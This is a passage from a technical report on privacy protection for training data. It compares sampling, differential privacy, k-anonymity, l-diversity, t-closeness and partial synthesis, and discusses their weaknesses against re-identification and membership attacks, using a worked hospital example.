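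Some of the same researchers had already disagreed about this. Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, among others, had criticised an earlier study, co-authored by de Montjoye, that found most people unique in credit card data. They showed how to anonymise a synthetic data set of that kind. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that the example did not resemble modern data with many attributes per person. Rocher and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. Sampling alone gives little deniability against someone who knows many precise facts about a person, though it gives much more against a neighbour who knows only the person's sex, approximate age and district.

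### What sampling does to a trained model

An attacker who can only query a model cannot search the sample for matches, and must first test whether a record was in it. Sampling makes this test harder by lowering the prior probability that any given person is in the sample. But it also leaves the model with fewer records to learn from, so each one may have more influence and be easier to detect.

Jebreel and colleagues recommend sampling, but also write that larger and more diverse training sets generally make membership attacks less precise. They criticise other researchers for training target models on small subsets of the available data and reserving as much as half for shadow models, because this causes overfitting and exaggerates the danger of these attacks. An organisation that discards half its records as a safeguard would create much the same conditions.

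The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. In *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks*, Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues (2020) varied the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 records for shopping and hospital data, and from 1,000 to 10,000 for census data, and found no significant effect on the attack's average accuracy. The size of the attacker's own data set mattered far more, raising accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%. However, their standard model was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on at most 16 features, and its accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between training and test data. Because this model hardly overfits with any amount of data, the experiment cannot show how much sampling increases overfitting. Average accuracy can also hide changes in the risk to a few unusual people.

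In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) studied networks pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, at a fixed false positive rate. The advantage fell as a power of the number of training examples per class. In their simplified theoretical model, it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the advantage would take four times as many examples per class.

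The earlier example of 10,000 candidates, with a TPR of 2.2% and an FPR of 0.1%, shows how the two effects combine. If the organisation trains on a random quarter of its records and the square-root rule holds, the advantage doubles from 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points.

| | All records | A random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Members among 10,000 candidates | 1,000 | 250 |
| Chance that the attack flags a given member | 2.2% | 4.3% |
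| Members flagged | 22 | about 11 |
| False alarms | 9 | about 10 |
| Precision | 71% | 52% |

Under these assumptions, sampling halves the number of people exposed and makes each positive result less reliable, but nearly doubles the risk to those who remain in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues' two statements are therefore compatible, as long as the attacker doesn't know who was sampled. An attacker who has other reasons to think a person was included gets the stronger signal without the lower prior.

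The average rule is of little use for judging outliers. Tobaben and colleagues found a similar power law for the most vulnerable records, but protecting them adequately took a very large amount of data. The hospital could not protect the 97-year-old woman by adding a few thousand ordinary patients' records, and she is already so easy to detect that removing that many would make little difference.

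Repeated sampling also weakens the protection. If the hospital retrains its model every month on a fresh 10% of its patients, a patient has a 72% chance of being in at least one of the year's twelve samples. Using the same sample each time avoids this, but then the same people bear the risk in every release.

How much sampling reduces accuracy depends on how much the model still gains from additional data. Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), found that error falls as a power of the training set's size in tasks such as translation, speech recognition and image classification, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. At those rates, halving the data would raise the error by 5% to 27%, so a model that was wrong 10% of the time would be wrong 10.5% to 12.7% of the time. Jebreel and colleagues object to differential privacy partly because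 even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in healthcare, particularly for rare diseases. The same objection applies to sampling, because a hospital with 20 cases of a rare disease would keep only about ten in a half sample.

### Sampling and differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a way to state exactly what sampling guarantees. Its parameter ε limits each record's influence, so adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε. A second parameter, δ, allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.

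Suppose an organisation uses each record with probability *q* and adds no noise. If a person's record is left out, the result is the same as if they had never been in the data, but if it is included, there is no limit on its influence. Sampling alone therefore gives a guarantee that fails with probability *q*. If the organisation samples 5% of 10,000 people, about 500 of them have no formal protection. Users of differential privacy normally want this failure probability, δ, to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

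Sampling becomes much more useful in combination with a noisy procedure, an effect known as privacy amplification. Let *P*₀ be the probability of some result when the person is not in the sample, and *P*₁ the probability when the person is. If the procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, then *P*₁ is at most *e*^ε times *P*₀. Anyone who doesn't know whether the person was sampled faces a mixture of the two cases:

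(1 − *q*) · *P*₀ + *q* · *P*₁ ≤ (1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1)) · *P*₀

If the person's record is removed from the original data, the probability is *P*₀, so including the record can multiply it by at most 1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1). A similar calculation covers results that the record makes less likely. The new parameter is therefore ln(1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1)).

| Share of records used | Original ε = 1 | Original ε = 8 |
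|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 0.017 | 3.4 |

Sampling multiplies a small ε by roughly the fraction of records sampled. But when ε is large, sampling a tenth of the records subtracts only about 2.3, which still leaves a weak guarantee.

Sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee but reduces accuracy, because the same noise distorts a small sample more than a large one. For an average of values within a known range, the necessary noise is inversely proportional to ε times the number of records. With *n* people, a 10% sample at ε = 1 needs noise proportional to 10/*n*. The full data at ε = 0.16 give the same guarantee with noise proportional to 6.3/*n* and no sampling error. An organisation that could use all its records for such a statistic would do better to add noise without sampling. Sampling helps more where an algorithm has to work on small batches anyway,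 as DP-SGD does when it trains a model.

Amplification also requires the choice of records to stay secret. The National Academies warn that survey respondents who reveal that they took part can cancel both the uncertainty about who was sampled and the improvement that sampling brings to differential privacy. Some surveys have encouraged participants to do this publicly, and the National Academies suggest that the Census Bureau might do better to advise people of the risk. In the example above, someone whose inclusion became known would have only the original guarantee of ε = 1. If the organisation had added no noise, that person would have no formal guarantee.

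The calculation also assumes that one person's presence does not affect who else is selected, which is not true of many surveys. Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes*, analysed cluster sampling, which selects whole groups such as schools, and stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of the population. They found that designs that depend on the data often fail to amplify privacy and can weaken it. For example, if the hospital sets each district's share of the sample according to its number of patients, one additional patient may change how many records it draws from several districts. The noise then has to hide more than one changed record. With cluster sampling, a model trained on everyone from a few hospitals may reveal which hospitals were chosen. An attacker who knows where a person was treated then knows whether that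 person was in the sample.

Sampling can also produce a meaningful privacy guarantee without added noise if the organisation removes rare records. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2012) combines sampling with k-anonymity, which requires every released record to be indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others. The method draws a random sample, replaces exact values with broader categories, then deletes any combination of values that appears fewer than *k* times.

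Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. The 97-year-old woman's record would never appear, because nobody shares its values. For a person in a large group, random sampling hides the difference that one record makes. Suppose 100 people have the same generalised record, the organisation samples 5% of the population, and ten copies appear in the release. This count is only about 1.06 times as likely with 100 people in the group as with 99, so it reveals almost nothing about whether any one of them was in the original data. The guarantee can still fail if an improbably large part of a group enters the sample, but this quickly becomes less likely as *k* grows.

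The result holds only if the organisation chooses the categories without looking at the data or with a differentially private method. Ordinary k-anonymity software fits the categories to the records, so the categories themselves can reveal that the data includes an unusual person.

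## l-diversity: forcing variety into confidential values

Sampling does little to protect the three men with diabetes if their colleague knows that the hospital used all three of their records. The colleague still learns the diagnosis because it is the same in every matching record. l-diversity addresses this problem by requiring every group of people who share quasi-identifiers to have varied confidential values. Researchers proposed it to fix a weakness in k-anonymity, which limits re-identification but places no requirements on the confidential values.

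### Why k-anonymity is not enough

In a k-anonymous table, each record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others, so someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers has at most a 1/*k* chance of picking the right record. The hospital's table is not k-anonymous for any *k* above 1, because nobody else shares the 97-year-old woman's quasi-identifiers. If the hospital deletes her record, the table becomes 3-anonymous, because the smallest remaining group is the three men.

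This limit does not help the three men, because the colleague can learn their diagnosis without picking out a record. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often everyone in a group shares a confidential value by chance. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and the confidential attribute has three equally common values. All five people in a group will have the same value with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore expose their members, 740 people in total. Uneven values make the problem much worse. If one value covered 80% of the records, all five people would share it in about a third of the groups.

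Larger groups help against homogeneity attacks, but not reliably. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) compares k-anonymity with a new method. On one data set, k-anonymity left some people open to these attacks at every group size tested, while the new method left none. On other data, the new method exposed fewer people than k-anonymity at *k* = 5 but more at 10, 15 and 20.

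Machanavajjhala and colleagues also describe a background knowledge attack, in which the attacker rules out some of the values in a group, as a friend of one of the four women could. If the group has *l* well-represented values, the attacker must rule out *l* − 1 of them to be certain of a person's value. The organisation can therefore set a level of protection without knowing what the attacker knows.

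### Measuring variety

The original principle requires *l* "well-represented" values in each group, a term that can be defined in several ways. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give two definitions, one based on entropy and the other on a recursive rule. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) adds the simplest, *distinct* l-diversity, which only counts the different values in each group. *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing* (Li and Li, 2009) reports that the most widely used version limits each value's share of the group.

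In the table below, *r*₁ is the number of records with the group's most common value, *r*₂ the number with the second most common, and so on down to *r*ₘ for the rarest. The last two columns give the highest *l* each group in the hospital's table reaches for diagnosis.

| Version | Requirement for each group | Three men | Four women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | At least *l* different values | 1 | 3 |
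| Entropy | Entropy of at least log *l* | 1 | 2.8 |
| Maximum share | No value in more than 1/*l* of the records | 1 | 2 |
| Recursive (*c*, *l*) | *r*₁ < *c* · (*r*ₗ + … + *r*ₘ) | 1 | 3, if *c* is above 2 |

Entropy is highest when all values are equally common. Half of the women have asthma, a quarter have diabetes and a quarter have depression, so the entropy of their diagnoses is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or about 1.04. This is the natural logarithm of 2.83, so the group is about as varied as one with 2.83 equally common diagnoses.

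The recursive version accounts for an attacker who can rule out some values. At *l* = 3, the most common value must occur less than *c* times as often as the third most common and all rarer values combined. For the women, this means 2 < *c* · 1. The organisation chooses *c*, and a smaller *c* requires the values in a group to be more evenly distributed.

Distinct l-diversity can give almost no protection. A group of 100 patients with 98 cases of diabetes, one of asthma and one of depression has three distinct values, but guessing diabetes for any patient in it would be right 98% of the time. The group's entropy diversity is only 1.1.

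The stricter versions can be impossible to satisfy. No grouping can give every group more entropy than the whole table has. If 90% of patients have heart problems and the rest all have the same other illness, entropy diversity cannot exceed about 1.4. Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore let an organisation list values that it doesn't mind disclosing, such as "healthy". They warn against publishing the healthy patients' records separately and unaltered. If the only possible values are "healthy" and "sick", anyone known to be in the data but missing from the healthy list must be sick.

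### How to make a table l-diverse

Most methods leave the confidential values unchanged and create variety by changing the quasi-identifiers, so that people with different confidential values end up in the same group.

**Generalisation** replaces exact values with broader ones. After deleting record 8, the hospital could merge the men and women into one group of seven by widening the age band to 30–49 and removing sex and district. The group would have four cases of diabetes, two of asthma and one of depression. The colleague's estimate of the chance that a particular man has diabetes would fall from 100% to 57%. But the estimate for each woman would rise from 25% to 57%, although only one of the four women has diabetes. Li and colleagues point out that false inferences can also harm people. By the maximum-share definition, the merged group would not be 2-diverse, because more than half of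 its members have diabetes.

A model trained on this table could not learn any difference between men in their forties from the North and women in their thirties from the South. According to Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, one advantage of k-anonymity is that an organisation only has to alter records in groups smaller than *k*. l-diversity can require changes to records outside those groups. Here, the women's group was already fairly varied, and the women lost detail only because the men's group needed their diagnoses to become varied enough.

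**Suppression** deletes values or whole records. It protects the 97-year-old woman but leaves the model with no very old patients to learn from. It works poorly for the men, because deleting one man's record leaves two with the same diagnosis.

**Microaggregation** forms groups of at least *k* similar records and replaces each person's numerical quasi-identifiers with the group's average. Patients aged 31, 34, 38 and 45 would all become 37. The model still receives a number, but cannot learn from age differences within the group. To achieve l-diversity, the organisation must also consider diagnoses when it forms the groups. This can put less similar people together and make the averages less accurate.

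**Anatomy** keeps the quasi-identifiers exact but separates them from the confidential values. One table lists each person's quasi-identifiers and a group number, and another lists the diagnoses in each group. If the hospital pairs record 1 with record 5, for example, an outsider sees a man in his forties and a woman in her thirties, one of whom has diabetes and the other asthma. A training algorithm can use their exact attributes but must treat both diagnoses as equally likely for each of them. Li and Li found that this approach, which they call bucketization, preserved substantially more useful information than generalisation. Their comparison considered only attribute disclosure, but exact quasi-identifiers also make it easier to recognise who is in the table.

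None of these methods hides a woman's diagnosis from someone who already knows her exact bill.

### When varied values still reveal something

l-diversity looks only at the values within a group and not at how common they are elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the example of a virus test that is positive for 1% of 10,000 people. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as possible, but its members' apparent risk rises from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positive results and one negative has exactly the same entropy as one with 49 negative results and one positive, although the first exposes its members to a damaging inference and the second hardly does.

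The requirement can also force changes that add little protection. A group with only negative results reveals little, since almost everyone tests negative, but it fails 2-diversity. Every group needs at least one of the 100 positive results to pass, so the table can have at most 100 groups. The organisation would lose a great deal of detail to hide negative results, which few people mind revealing.

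Distinct values can also reveal information if they are too similar. The three men's treatment costs all differ, but a colleague still learns that each man's bill was between €2,400 and €5,900. Diagnoses can be similar too, as in a group whose members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer.

Li and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 30,162 records from the Adult data set, a widely used extract from the US census. They sorted its 14 occupations into three classes of similar work and looked for groups whose members all belonged to one class. Of the 21 tables that satisfied entropy 2-diversity with as little generalisation as possible, 13 contained such groups. In one table, an attacker could infer the occupation class of 916 people.

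### Attacks that exploit the method

An attacker who knows how an organisation protects its data can use that knowledge to infer confidential values. Suppose the hospital merges groups only when one of them has a single diagnosis. The colleague sees the merged group of seven and knows that it contains three men and four women. Since both groups were already large enough, the hospital must have merged them because everyone in one group had the same diagnosis. Only diabetes occurs often enough to account for a whole group, so either all the men have it or all the women do.

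Fifteen assignments of the seven diagnoses remain possible. In 12 of them all three men have diabetes, and in the other three all four women do. If every assignment was equally likely beforehand, the colleague's estimate that any given man has diabetes rises from 57% to 80%, although the published table has not changed. This kind of inference is called a minimality attack. *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* (Cormode, Li and colleagues, 2010) attributes the problem to over-eager attempts to minimise information loss, and notes that researchers had demonstrated the attack against a variety of algorithms.

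One proposed defence is to form groups using only the quasi-identifiers, so that the grouping reveals nothing about the diagnoses. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), Cohen showed that this is not enough, using an attack called *downcoding* that recovers quasi-identifiers hidden by generalisation. Suppose two matching records both give an age of 30–49, and the organisation never generalises more than it must. If both people were in their thirties, or both in their forties, it would have used a narrower band, so one must be in their thirties and the other in their forties. Cohen proved that, for some distributions of data, combining such clues can recover a large share of the hidden details without any outside information.

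Defenders of k-anonymity often suggest treating every attribute as a quasi-identifier, which avoids guessing what an attacker knows. With no separate confidential attribute left, l-diversity adds nothing to k-anonymity. Cohen's attack works even then, provided the generalisation is minimal and follows a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent. It does not work against Anatomy, which leaves the quasi-identifiers exact.

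Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that organisations rarely use minimum generalisation, because it is computationally hard to find. Organisations instead use approximate methods that generalise more than necessary, often combined with suppression, which nobody can reverse. This answer is only partly convincing, because Cohen's attack requires only that no single further refinement be possible, a weaker property that Cohen notes is computationally tractable. However, Cohen knew of no common free anonymisation software that guarantees this property, and did not test the attack on such software. The proof shows that the definition of k-anonymity permits unsafe methods, but not that most k-anonymous tables are easy to reverse.

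Cohen also attacked a real data set that Harvard and MIT had published about students on their online learning platform, edX. Experts had made it k-anonymous with *k* = 5 to comply with US education privacy law. Cohen used LinkedIn to re-identify three students and found that thousands more were potentially vulnerable.

Releases that look safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. Suppose a woman visits two hospitals, and both publish 3-diverse tables. The diagnoses in her group are diabetes, asthma and depression at the first hospital, and asthma, migraine and anaemia at the second. If both visits were for the same illness, it must be asthma. *(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement for linked data sets, under which l-diversity must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that k-anonymity is unsuitable for repeated releases about the same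 people. Differential privacy at least provides a rule for adding up the privacy losses from each release.

### Repairs: t-closeness and probabilistic k-anonymity

t-closeness, which Li and colleagues proposed, compares each group with the whole table. The distribution of the confidential attribute in a group may differ from its distribution in the table by no more than a threshold *t*. For the virus test, the half-positive group is at a distance of 0.49 from the table and the all-negative group at 0.01. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore forbid the first and allow the second, as common sense suggests.

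The usual measure is the *earth mover's distance*, which treats one distribution as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to reshape it into the other. Moving earth between similar values takes less work, so the measure also detects groups with similar values. Li and colleagues give an example with nine salaries, from 3,000 to 11,000. Two groups each have three distinct salaries, but the group with the three lowest has a distance of 0.375 from the table, while the group with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of only 0.167.

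However, the distance does not measure an attacker's gain well, because a rise in someone's apparent risk from 1% to 11% counts the same as one from 40% to 50%. t-closeness also assumes that the distribution in the whole table is safe to reveal. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez note that this assumption fails if a value, such as the turnover of the largest firm in an industry, points to a particular person or firm. The hospital bill of €412,000 raises the same problem. The assumption also fails if everyone in the table has the same illness, because every group then matches the table perfectly.

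The more basic difficulty is that t-closeness deliberately weakens the relationship between quasi-identifiers and confidential values. Li and colleagues accept this because a clear view of that relationship allows attribute disclosure. But a model that predicts a diagnosis from age and sex depends on the same relationship. At *t* = 0, the quasi-identifiers alone would be useless for predicting the diagnosis.

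Probabilistic k-anonymity addresses the attacks on generalisation. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez recommend it because it limits the attacker's success directly instead of prescribing the table's form. An attacker who knows the treated table, the method and any outside data with names must have at most a 1/*k* chance of correctly linking a person to a record. A method therefore fails the definition if an attacker can reverse it enough to exceed this limit.

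Records no longer have to look identical, so an organisation can put similar records into groups of *k* and randomly exchange their quasi-identifiers within each group. This preserves the average and variance of every column exactly, but distorts the relationships between columns. The definition still doesn't cover confidential values, so the three men would also need l-diversity or t-closeness. The organisation must also show that its method meets the limit, which is harder than counting matching rows.

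Researchers still disagree about this family of methods. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) lists k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness as the three main anonymisation methods in common use. *Anonymity-washing* (Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues, 2025) calls k-anonymity and l-diversity "outdated or insufficient" and says they have repeatedly failed against modern re-identification attacks. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez think that both this family and differential privacy have flaws, but that the repairs make k-anonymity a sound choice for a single release. The attacks support a narrower view, that the repairs deal with specific weaknesses but don't solve the problem of repeated releases. An organisation that treats only some attributes as quasi-identifiers also still has to guess correctly what attackers know.

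### What carries over to a trained model

If the hospital trains a model only on the treated table, the model cannot reveal more about the original records than the table does, because training is a calculation that anyone with the table could do. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez make the general point that processing released data without access to the originals cannot raise the probability of re-identification. The limit therefore also applies to a model, even though a model has no rows to count.

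This is an upper bound. If the hospital keeps the table private and outsiders can only query the model, they will often learn much less. An organisation that protects a private training table as strictly as a published one may therefore give up more accuracy than it needs to.

The bound applies only if the original data plays no part in training. If developers use it to choose features, tune settings or train the model further, information from it can reach the model untreated. Training a new model each month on newly treated data also raises the problem of repeated releases, although an attacker who sees only the models will find this harder to exploit.

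The treated table may itself reveal a good deal. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) note in *The Cost of Privacy* that generalisation and suppression do not prevent membership disclosure. Because the hospital's merged group still has exact treatment costs, only one record has a cost of €5,900, and an attacker could test whether that record was in the training data. If the hospital had kept the 97-year-old woman's record and only widened her age band, her bill of €412,000 could still have had an outsized effect on the model.

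The model also learns any group patterns that remain after merging. A model trained on the original table to predict diagnoses could predict diabetes for men in their forties from the North almost every time. One trained on the merged table would give everyone between 30 and 49 a diabetes probability of about 57%. If half of a group has a rare disease, a well-calibrated model will predict a risk of about 50% for each member, so the model has the same weakness with skewed values as l-diversity.

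### The cost in accuracy

Brickell and Shmatikov compared this kind of treatment with two much simpler precautions, deleting all the quasi-identifiers or deleting the confidential attribute. Either deletion prevents an attacker who knows only the quasi-identifiers from linking them to confidential values, so the more elaborate methods are worthwhile only if they leave the data noticeably more useful.

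One experiment used 45,222 records from the Adult data, with age, sex and race as the quasi-identifiers and occupation as the confidential attribute. An attacker who always guessed the most common occupation overall would be right 13.3% of the time. The table below shows how much the attacker gained by guessing the most common occupation in the target's group instead. The l-diversity results use the recursive version with *c* = 3.

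| Treatment | Attacker's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| k-anonymity, *k* = 10 | 9.6 |
| k-anonymity, *k* = 1,000 | 8.9 |
| l-diversity, *l* = 2 | 9.7 |
| l-diversity, *l* = 5 | 9.4 |
| l-diversity, *l* = 10 | 4.0 |
| t-closeness, *t* = 0.4 | 9.2 |
| t-closeness, *t* = 0.2 | 4.0 |
| All quasi-identifiers deleted | 0 |

Moderate settings made almost no difference. This is partly because grouping people by age, sex and race leaves many in each group, so the attacker was right less than a quarter of the time even without treatment. The stricter settings reduced the attacker's gain by more than half.

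The researchers then trained classifiers to predict marital status. The accuracy was 69.5% with all the original data and 69.3% after they deleted occupation, so a treated table could improve on deletion by at most 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the treated tables did worse than those trained without occupation. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that these methods destroy nearly all of the data's value for such tasks while adding only a little privacy.

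Li and Li, who had introduced t-closeness with a co-author, replied that this comparison was bound to favour deletion. The researcher in the experiments could use attributes that the attacker didn't know, and so started with better predictions and had less to gain from the quasi-identifiers.

They also argued that privacy and usefulness are not comparable, because privacy depends on the worst outcome for any individual, while small pieces of useful knowledge add up across society. Learning that half the people near a small town have cancer could lead researchers to a source of pollution, but learning that one of two people in a group has cancer exposes both to suspicion and has no scientific value.

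Li and Li therefore measured how well treated tables preserve statistics about large populations. For every subgroup with at least 5% of the Adult records, they compared the distribution of occupations estimated from the treated table with the true one. On a scale where 0 means no loss, deleting all the quasi-identifiers gave a loss of 0.05, while the treated tables' loss was always below 0.04 and often below 0.02. t-closeness gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness. l-diversity did poorly because it does not limit how far a group can differ from the whole table.

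This is a good defence of using treated tables for statistics, but a weaker defence of using them to train classifiers. Li and Li did not measure classification because protecting against attribute disclosure also limits how well a classifier can predict the confidential attribute, a point on which the two sides largely agree. For example, a hospital cannot expect a good model for predicting diagnosis from age, sex and district if it hides how diagnosis relates to them.

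Accuracy may suffer much less if the model predicts something else. Algorithms can choose generalisations that preserve the details most useful for a particular task, and some models lose little accuracy without the quasi-identifiers. Brickell and Shmatikov trained decision trees to predict six attributes in the Adult data, with and without age, sex and race. Removing these three reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 58.6% for marital status, but by no more than 2.2 percentage points for each of the other five attributes. For salary, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.4%. These results come from one census extract and fairly simple models, but any organisation can repeat the test on its own data. If the model does nearly as well without the quasi-identifiers, deleting them is simpler than making the table l-diverse and gives better protection against an attacker who knows only those attributes.

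## Partial synthesis: replacing outlying values

Partial synthesis keeps the 97-year-old woman's record and replaces only her bill of €412,000, with a random draw from a statistical model of similar patients' bills. Deleting the record would remove the only very old patient from the training data, and widening her age band would leave the bill exposed.

In a report on a US survey of people with doctorates, America's DataHub Consortium (2026) notes that making the other columns coarser as well is often not enough, because most records in a comprehensive data set stay unique.

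### From missing answers to synthetic ones

Partial synthesis comes from imputation, which statisticians use to fill gaps in surveys. In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin introduced in the 1970s, they fill each gap several times, adding random variation to the predicted value. The differences between the completed copies show how uncertain the filled-in values are. In 1993, Rubin and Roderick Little each suggested using the technique to protect answers that respondents had given. *Comparing Fully and Partially Synthetic Datasets for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Drechsler, Bender and Rässler, 2008) describes both proposals.

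Rubin's proposal leads to *fully synthetic* data. The agency treats the answers of everyone outside the survey as missing, generates them, and publishes samples from this artificial population. Little instead proposed replacing only the values that are especially sensitive or could identify someone. This gives *partially synthetic* data, in which each record still belongs to a real person.

After partial synthesis, an attacker can still look for a particular person's record. Rubin's method, full synthesis, prevents this, although fully synthetic data can leak information in other ways. Full synthesis also needs a good model of every column, and errors in one column spread to the columns generated from it. Partial synthesis exactly preserves the relationships between the columns it doesn't change.

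The terms have since become looser. Hu and Bowen (2023) point out in *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* that many people now call a data set fully synthetic if all its columns are synthetic, even if nobody created an artificial population.

### How to replace a value

The procedure has four steps:

1. The organisation chooses the cells to replace. These can be whole columns or a few outlying values.
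2. It fits a model, the *synthesiser*, that predicts the chosen attribute from the others, such as cost from age, sex, district and diagnosis.
3. For each chosen cell, it draws a random value from the distribution that the synthesiser predicts for that record.
4. It repeats the draws to produce *m* copies of the data. According to Hu and Bowen, common choices for *m* are three, five, ten and twenty.

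If several columns need replacing, the organisation usually replaces them in order, using the new values in one column to help generate the next. Traditionally, it also draws new parameters for the synthesiser each time, to reflect uncertainty about the model. Reiter and Kinney (2012) showed in *Inferentially Valid, Partially Synthetic Data* that the organisation can instead keep the parameters fixed at their most probable values and still get valid results.

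Eight records are too few to fit a synthesiser, so suppose the hospital has several thousand and fits a regression to the logarithm of cost. For a 97-year-old woman from the South with a rare disease, the model predicts a typical cost of €20,000, with about two-thirds of such patients between €8,000 and €50,000. Five draws from the model might be €8,700, €24,000, €55,000, €15,000 and €38,000. Only about one draw in 2,000 would be €412,000 or more.

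Someone who has heard about the bill can no longer find it. But someone who knows the woman's age can still find her record and learn her real diagnosis, so the hospital would have to replace her age or diagnosis as well. *A multiple imputation approach to disclosure limitation for high-age individuals* proposes replacing very high ages, which US health privacy rules restrict. The standard solution of putting everyone above some age in a single category loses a lot of information in studies that follow people for many years.

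Partial synthesis protects the three men with diabetes much less. A synthesiser trained on their records would predict diabetes for men in their forties from the North, so most of the replacement diagnoses would be diabetes again. The method hides values that are unusual given a person's other attributes, while l-diversity deals with values that are too predictable.

### Regression and decision trees

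A regression synthesiser assumes a particular form for the relationship between the attributes, and if that form is wrong, the replacement values will be wrong too. Income is often difficult to model because its distribution is so skewed. Hu and Bowen describe a study of US health survey data that synthesised income in two stages, first a yes-or-no version and then the amount. The synthetic incomes resembled the real ones much more closely than those from a single regression.

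*Using CART to Generate Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata* (Reiter, 2003) studies decision trees as an alternative. A tree repeatedly splits the records in two using a question, such as whether the patient is over 80, chosen to make the values within each group as alike as possible. It stops when the groups, known as leaves, are small or uniform enough. To replace a patient's cost, the organisation uses the patient's other attributes to find the matching leaf, then draws one of the real costs in it.

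Trees can capture irregular patterns without anyone having to specify them in a formula. Khan, Reje and Buchegger (2022), in *Utility Assessment of Synthetic Data Generation Methods*, compared several synthesisers on three data sets and found that tree-based ones generally preserved the results of analyses best. They tested full synthesis, but the same kinds of synthesiser are also used for partial synthesis.

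However, a simple tree can only return values that real people had. If the woman's leaf contains five patients, each draw for her has a one in five chance of being her real bill, €412,000. With five copies, that bill has a 67% chance of appearing next to her other attributes at least once.

Regression can also reproduce the outlying value it is meant to hide. If the woman is the only patient with her disease and the regression has a separate term for each disease, an ordinary fit will pass exactly through her bill. The draws will then scatter around €412,000 instead of €20,000. The hospital can prevent this by fitting the synthesiser without her record, but then her bill contributes nothing to the model of costs.

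### Combining the results from several copies

Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, provided a method for drawing statistical conclusions from the *m* copies. The analyst calculates the same estimate on each copy, such as an average or a regression coefficient, and takes the mean of the results. The variance of this combined estimate is:

*T* = *ū* + *b*/*m*

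Here *ū* is the average of the variances the analyst calculates within each copy, and *b* is the variance of the *m* estimates around their mean. The first term is roughly the uncertainty the real data would have had. The second is the uncertainty added by the random draws, and it shrinks as the number of copies grows.

Suppose that five copies give average costs of 10.2, 10.6, 9.9, 10.4 and 10.1 thousand euros, and that *ū* is 0.25. The calculation is:

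- The combined estimate is 51.2 / 5 = 10.24.
- The squared differences from 10.24 add up to 0.292, so *b* = 0.292 / 4 = 0.073.
- The variance is 0.25 + 0.073 / 5, or about 0.265.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.51, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9.2 to 11.2. Synthesis accounts for less than 6% of the variance.

If the five copies had instead filled in missing answers, the correct variance would be *ū* + (1 + 1/*m*)*b*, or about 0.34. The extra *b* accounts for uncertainty about the missing answers, which remains however many copies are made. Partial synthesis doesn't need this term because the organisation had the real answers when it fitted the synthesiser.

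The rule assumes that the synthesiser is correct. If the synthesiser consistently generates costs that are too low for very old patients, all five estimates will be too low by a similar amount, *b* will stay small, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error.

### Why more copies can reveal more

Additional copies improve the statistics but give an attacker more draws to compare. Freiman, Lauger and Reiter (2017), in *Data Synthesis and Perturbation for the American Community Survey*, tested this risk at the US Census Bureau with public data on about 2,500 adults in one area of Washington, DC. They synthesized every column, using trees with at least five records in each leaf, and produced 50 copies. They set the highest wage in the original data at various levels between $1 million and $2 million and tried to work it out from the synthetic copies.

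When the synthesiser drew wages directly from the leaves, the attack was easy. The researchers took the highest wage in each of the 50 copies, and the median of these was within 0.1% of the real maximum.

They then added noise by drawing from a smoothed version of each leaf. When no draw could exceed the leaf's highest real wage, the largest value in all 50 copies was almost equal to the true maximum. Allowing draws up to 1.5 times as high for the top earners did not hide the true maximum, because an attacker who knew the limit could divide the largest value by 1.5 to estimate it. At the two highest noise settings, this estimate was within 4% of the truth.

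The noise also made the data less accurate. With the most noise and the higher limit, the average wage rose from $69,311 to $83,280. The synthesiser rejected draws outside the permitted range, and more of these were too low than too high.

Freiman and colleagues concluded that releasing one synthetic copy might protect the highest wage well enough if there was plenty of noise and draws could go well above the real values. Fifty copies are more than an agency would normally release, and the highest wage is the hardest to hide. Still, they decided to explore regression for wages and keep trees for categories and numbers with few possible values.

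### Training one model

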